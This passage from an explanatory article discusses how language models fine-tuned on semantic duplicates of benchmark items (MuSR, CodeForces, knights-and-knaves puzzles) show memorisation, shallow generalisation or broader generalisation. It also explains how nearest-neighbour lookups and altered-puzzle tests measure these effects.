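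The rate is realistic for short programming exercises, which are common online, but the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Because every seen item had four duplicates, MuSR made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, which is plenty for a model to learn what a MuSR problem looks like.

### What the lookup misses

These experiments expose two gaps in a comparison with the lookup. First, the nearest training item is often not the one that matters. Only 28.4% of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, had a semantic duplicate as their closest match, while 75.9% had one among the 100 closest in at least one of the training datasets. A lookup with k = 1 would miss the duplicate for most of the problems that have one. A larger k doesn't solve this, because dozens of irrelevant items would outvote the one useful item.

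The reason is that 63% of the CodeForces duplicates shared an algorithm with the test problem but had a different problem statement, and an embedding mostly reflects what the statement is about. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore used similarity only to collect candidates, then had a language model judge each pair. The shop can do the same before a removal experiment by retrieving the 100 nearest messages and asking a model which ones depend on the same point. The model will miss some. When the researchers checked their judge against their own labels, it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem.

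Copying also doesn't explain the gains on items with no duplicate in the training set. For an unseen murder mystery, the nearest training item would be a different mystery with a different culprit. Copying an answer such as "the first suspect" from it should be right about half the time, but the model in the main experiment got 87% right, which counts as generalisation by the definition used here.

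Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalisation when training on duplicates of some items in a benchmark improves performance on the other items but not on related benchmarks. It lies between copying labels and understanding the task in general. A model might learn that the culprit in a MuSR mystery is the suspect with a means, a motive and an opportunity. That procedure works on every mystery built from the same kind of tree, but not on a detective story built differently. The gain on MBPP did carry over to HumanEval, so what a model learns from semantic duplicates isn't always this narrow.

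No improvement to the lookup would detect shallow generalisation, because the model is doing more than copying. The shop needs a control set, such as messages from another retailer sorted into the same categories, on which the untuned model already scores well above chance. If fine-tuning improves results on the shop's own messages but not on the control set, the model has learned the habits of this shop's customers and staff. That may be all the shop wants, and Spiesberger and colleagues raise the same objection to their own project. They note that shallow generalisation may be good enough in practice if developers can bring every common task into the training data.

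### Altered puzzles

An earlier study, *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024), tested for memorisation by altering the training items after fine-tuning, which requires no further training. It used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Each character makes a statement, and the solver works out who is which. The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, mostly on 1,000 puzzles at a time, then altered one statement, or part of one, in each training puzzle so that the solution changed. A model that had only stored the old solution would now be wrong.

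Their memorisation score is the share of puzzles that a model solves in the original form but not in the altered one:

$$\text{LiMem}=\text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{consistency})$$

Consistency is the fraction of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If the model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 50 of those 90 after the change, the score is 0.90 × (1 − 50/90) = 0.40. An altered puzzle is in effect a deliberately constructed mismatch item, since its nearest training example is almost identical but has a different answer.

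The models solved nearly all the easier training puzzles and had high memorisation scores, about 50% for puzzles with eight characters. Yet their accuracy on new puzzles rose over the same period. As training went on, Llama3-8B memorised more puzzles in total, but it failed on a smaller fraction of the training puzzles it had solved when they were altered. Training on puzzles with one number of characters usually helped the models solve puzzles with other numbers. After training on 10,000 eight-character puzzles with answers and no reasoning, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, compared with almost none before. Such a puzzle has 256 possible answers, so copying a neighbour's answer could hardly have achieved that accuracy.

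Xie and colleagues also ran the relabelling test with every training answer wrong. Llama3-8B still improved on new puzzles. They suggest that it learned from the characters whose roles were still labelled correctly, but their procedure left fewer than half of the roles correct on average, so this can't be the whole explanation. Some of the gain may have come from learning the form of the answer. GPT-4o-mini improved when no more than half of the answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

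Weaknesses other than memorisation can also raise the score. When the researchers told the models that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero and Llama3-8B's score rose to about 80%. The models probably kept using the usual meaning of "knight", which they could do without remembering any particular puzzle.

The Qwen models trained with exact copies show the same combination on a different task. They got 99% to 100% of the seen mysteries right, so they had evidently memorised them, and they also did better on the unseen ones than models trained without duplicates. The later study also includes a test outside the benchmark. Xie and colleagues changed the number of characters and the wording, but every test puzzle was still about knights and knaves, so their results don't show whether the models generalised shallowly or improved at logical reasoning more broadly.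 Testing the same fine-tuned models on grid puzzles like those in ZebraLogic would help to distinguish the two.
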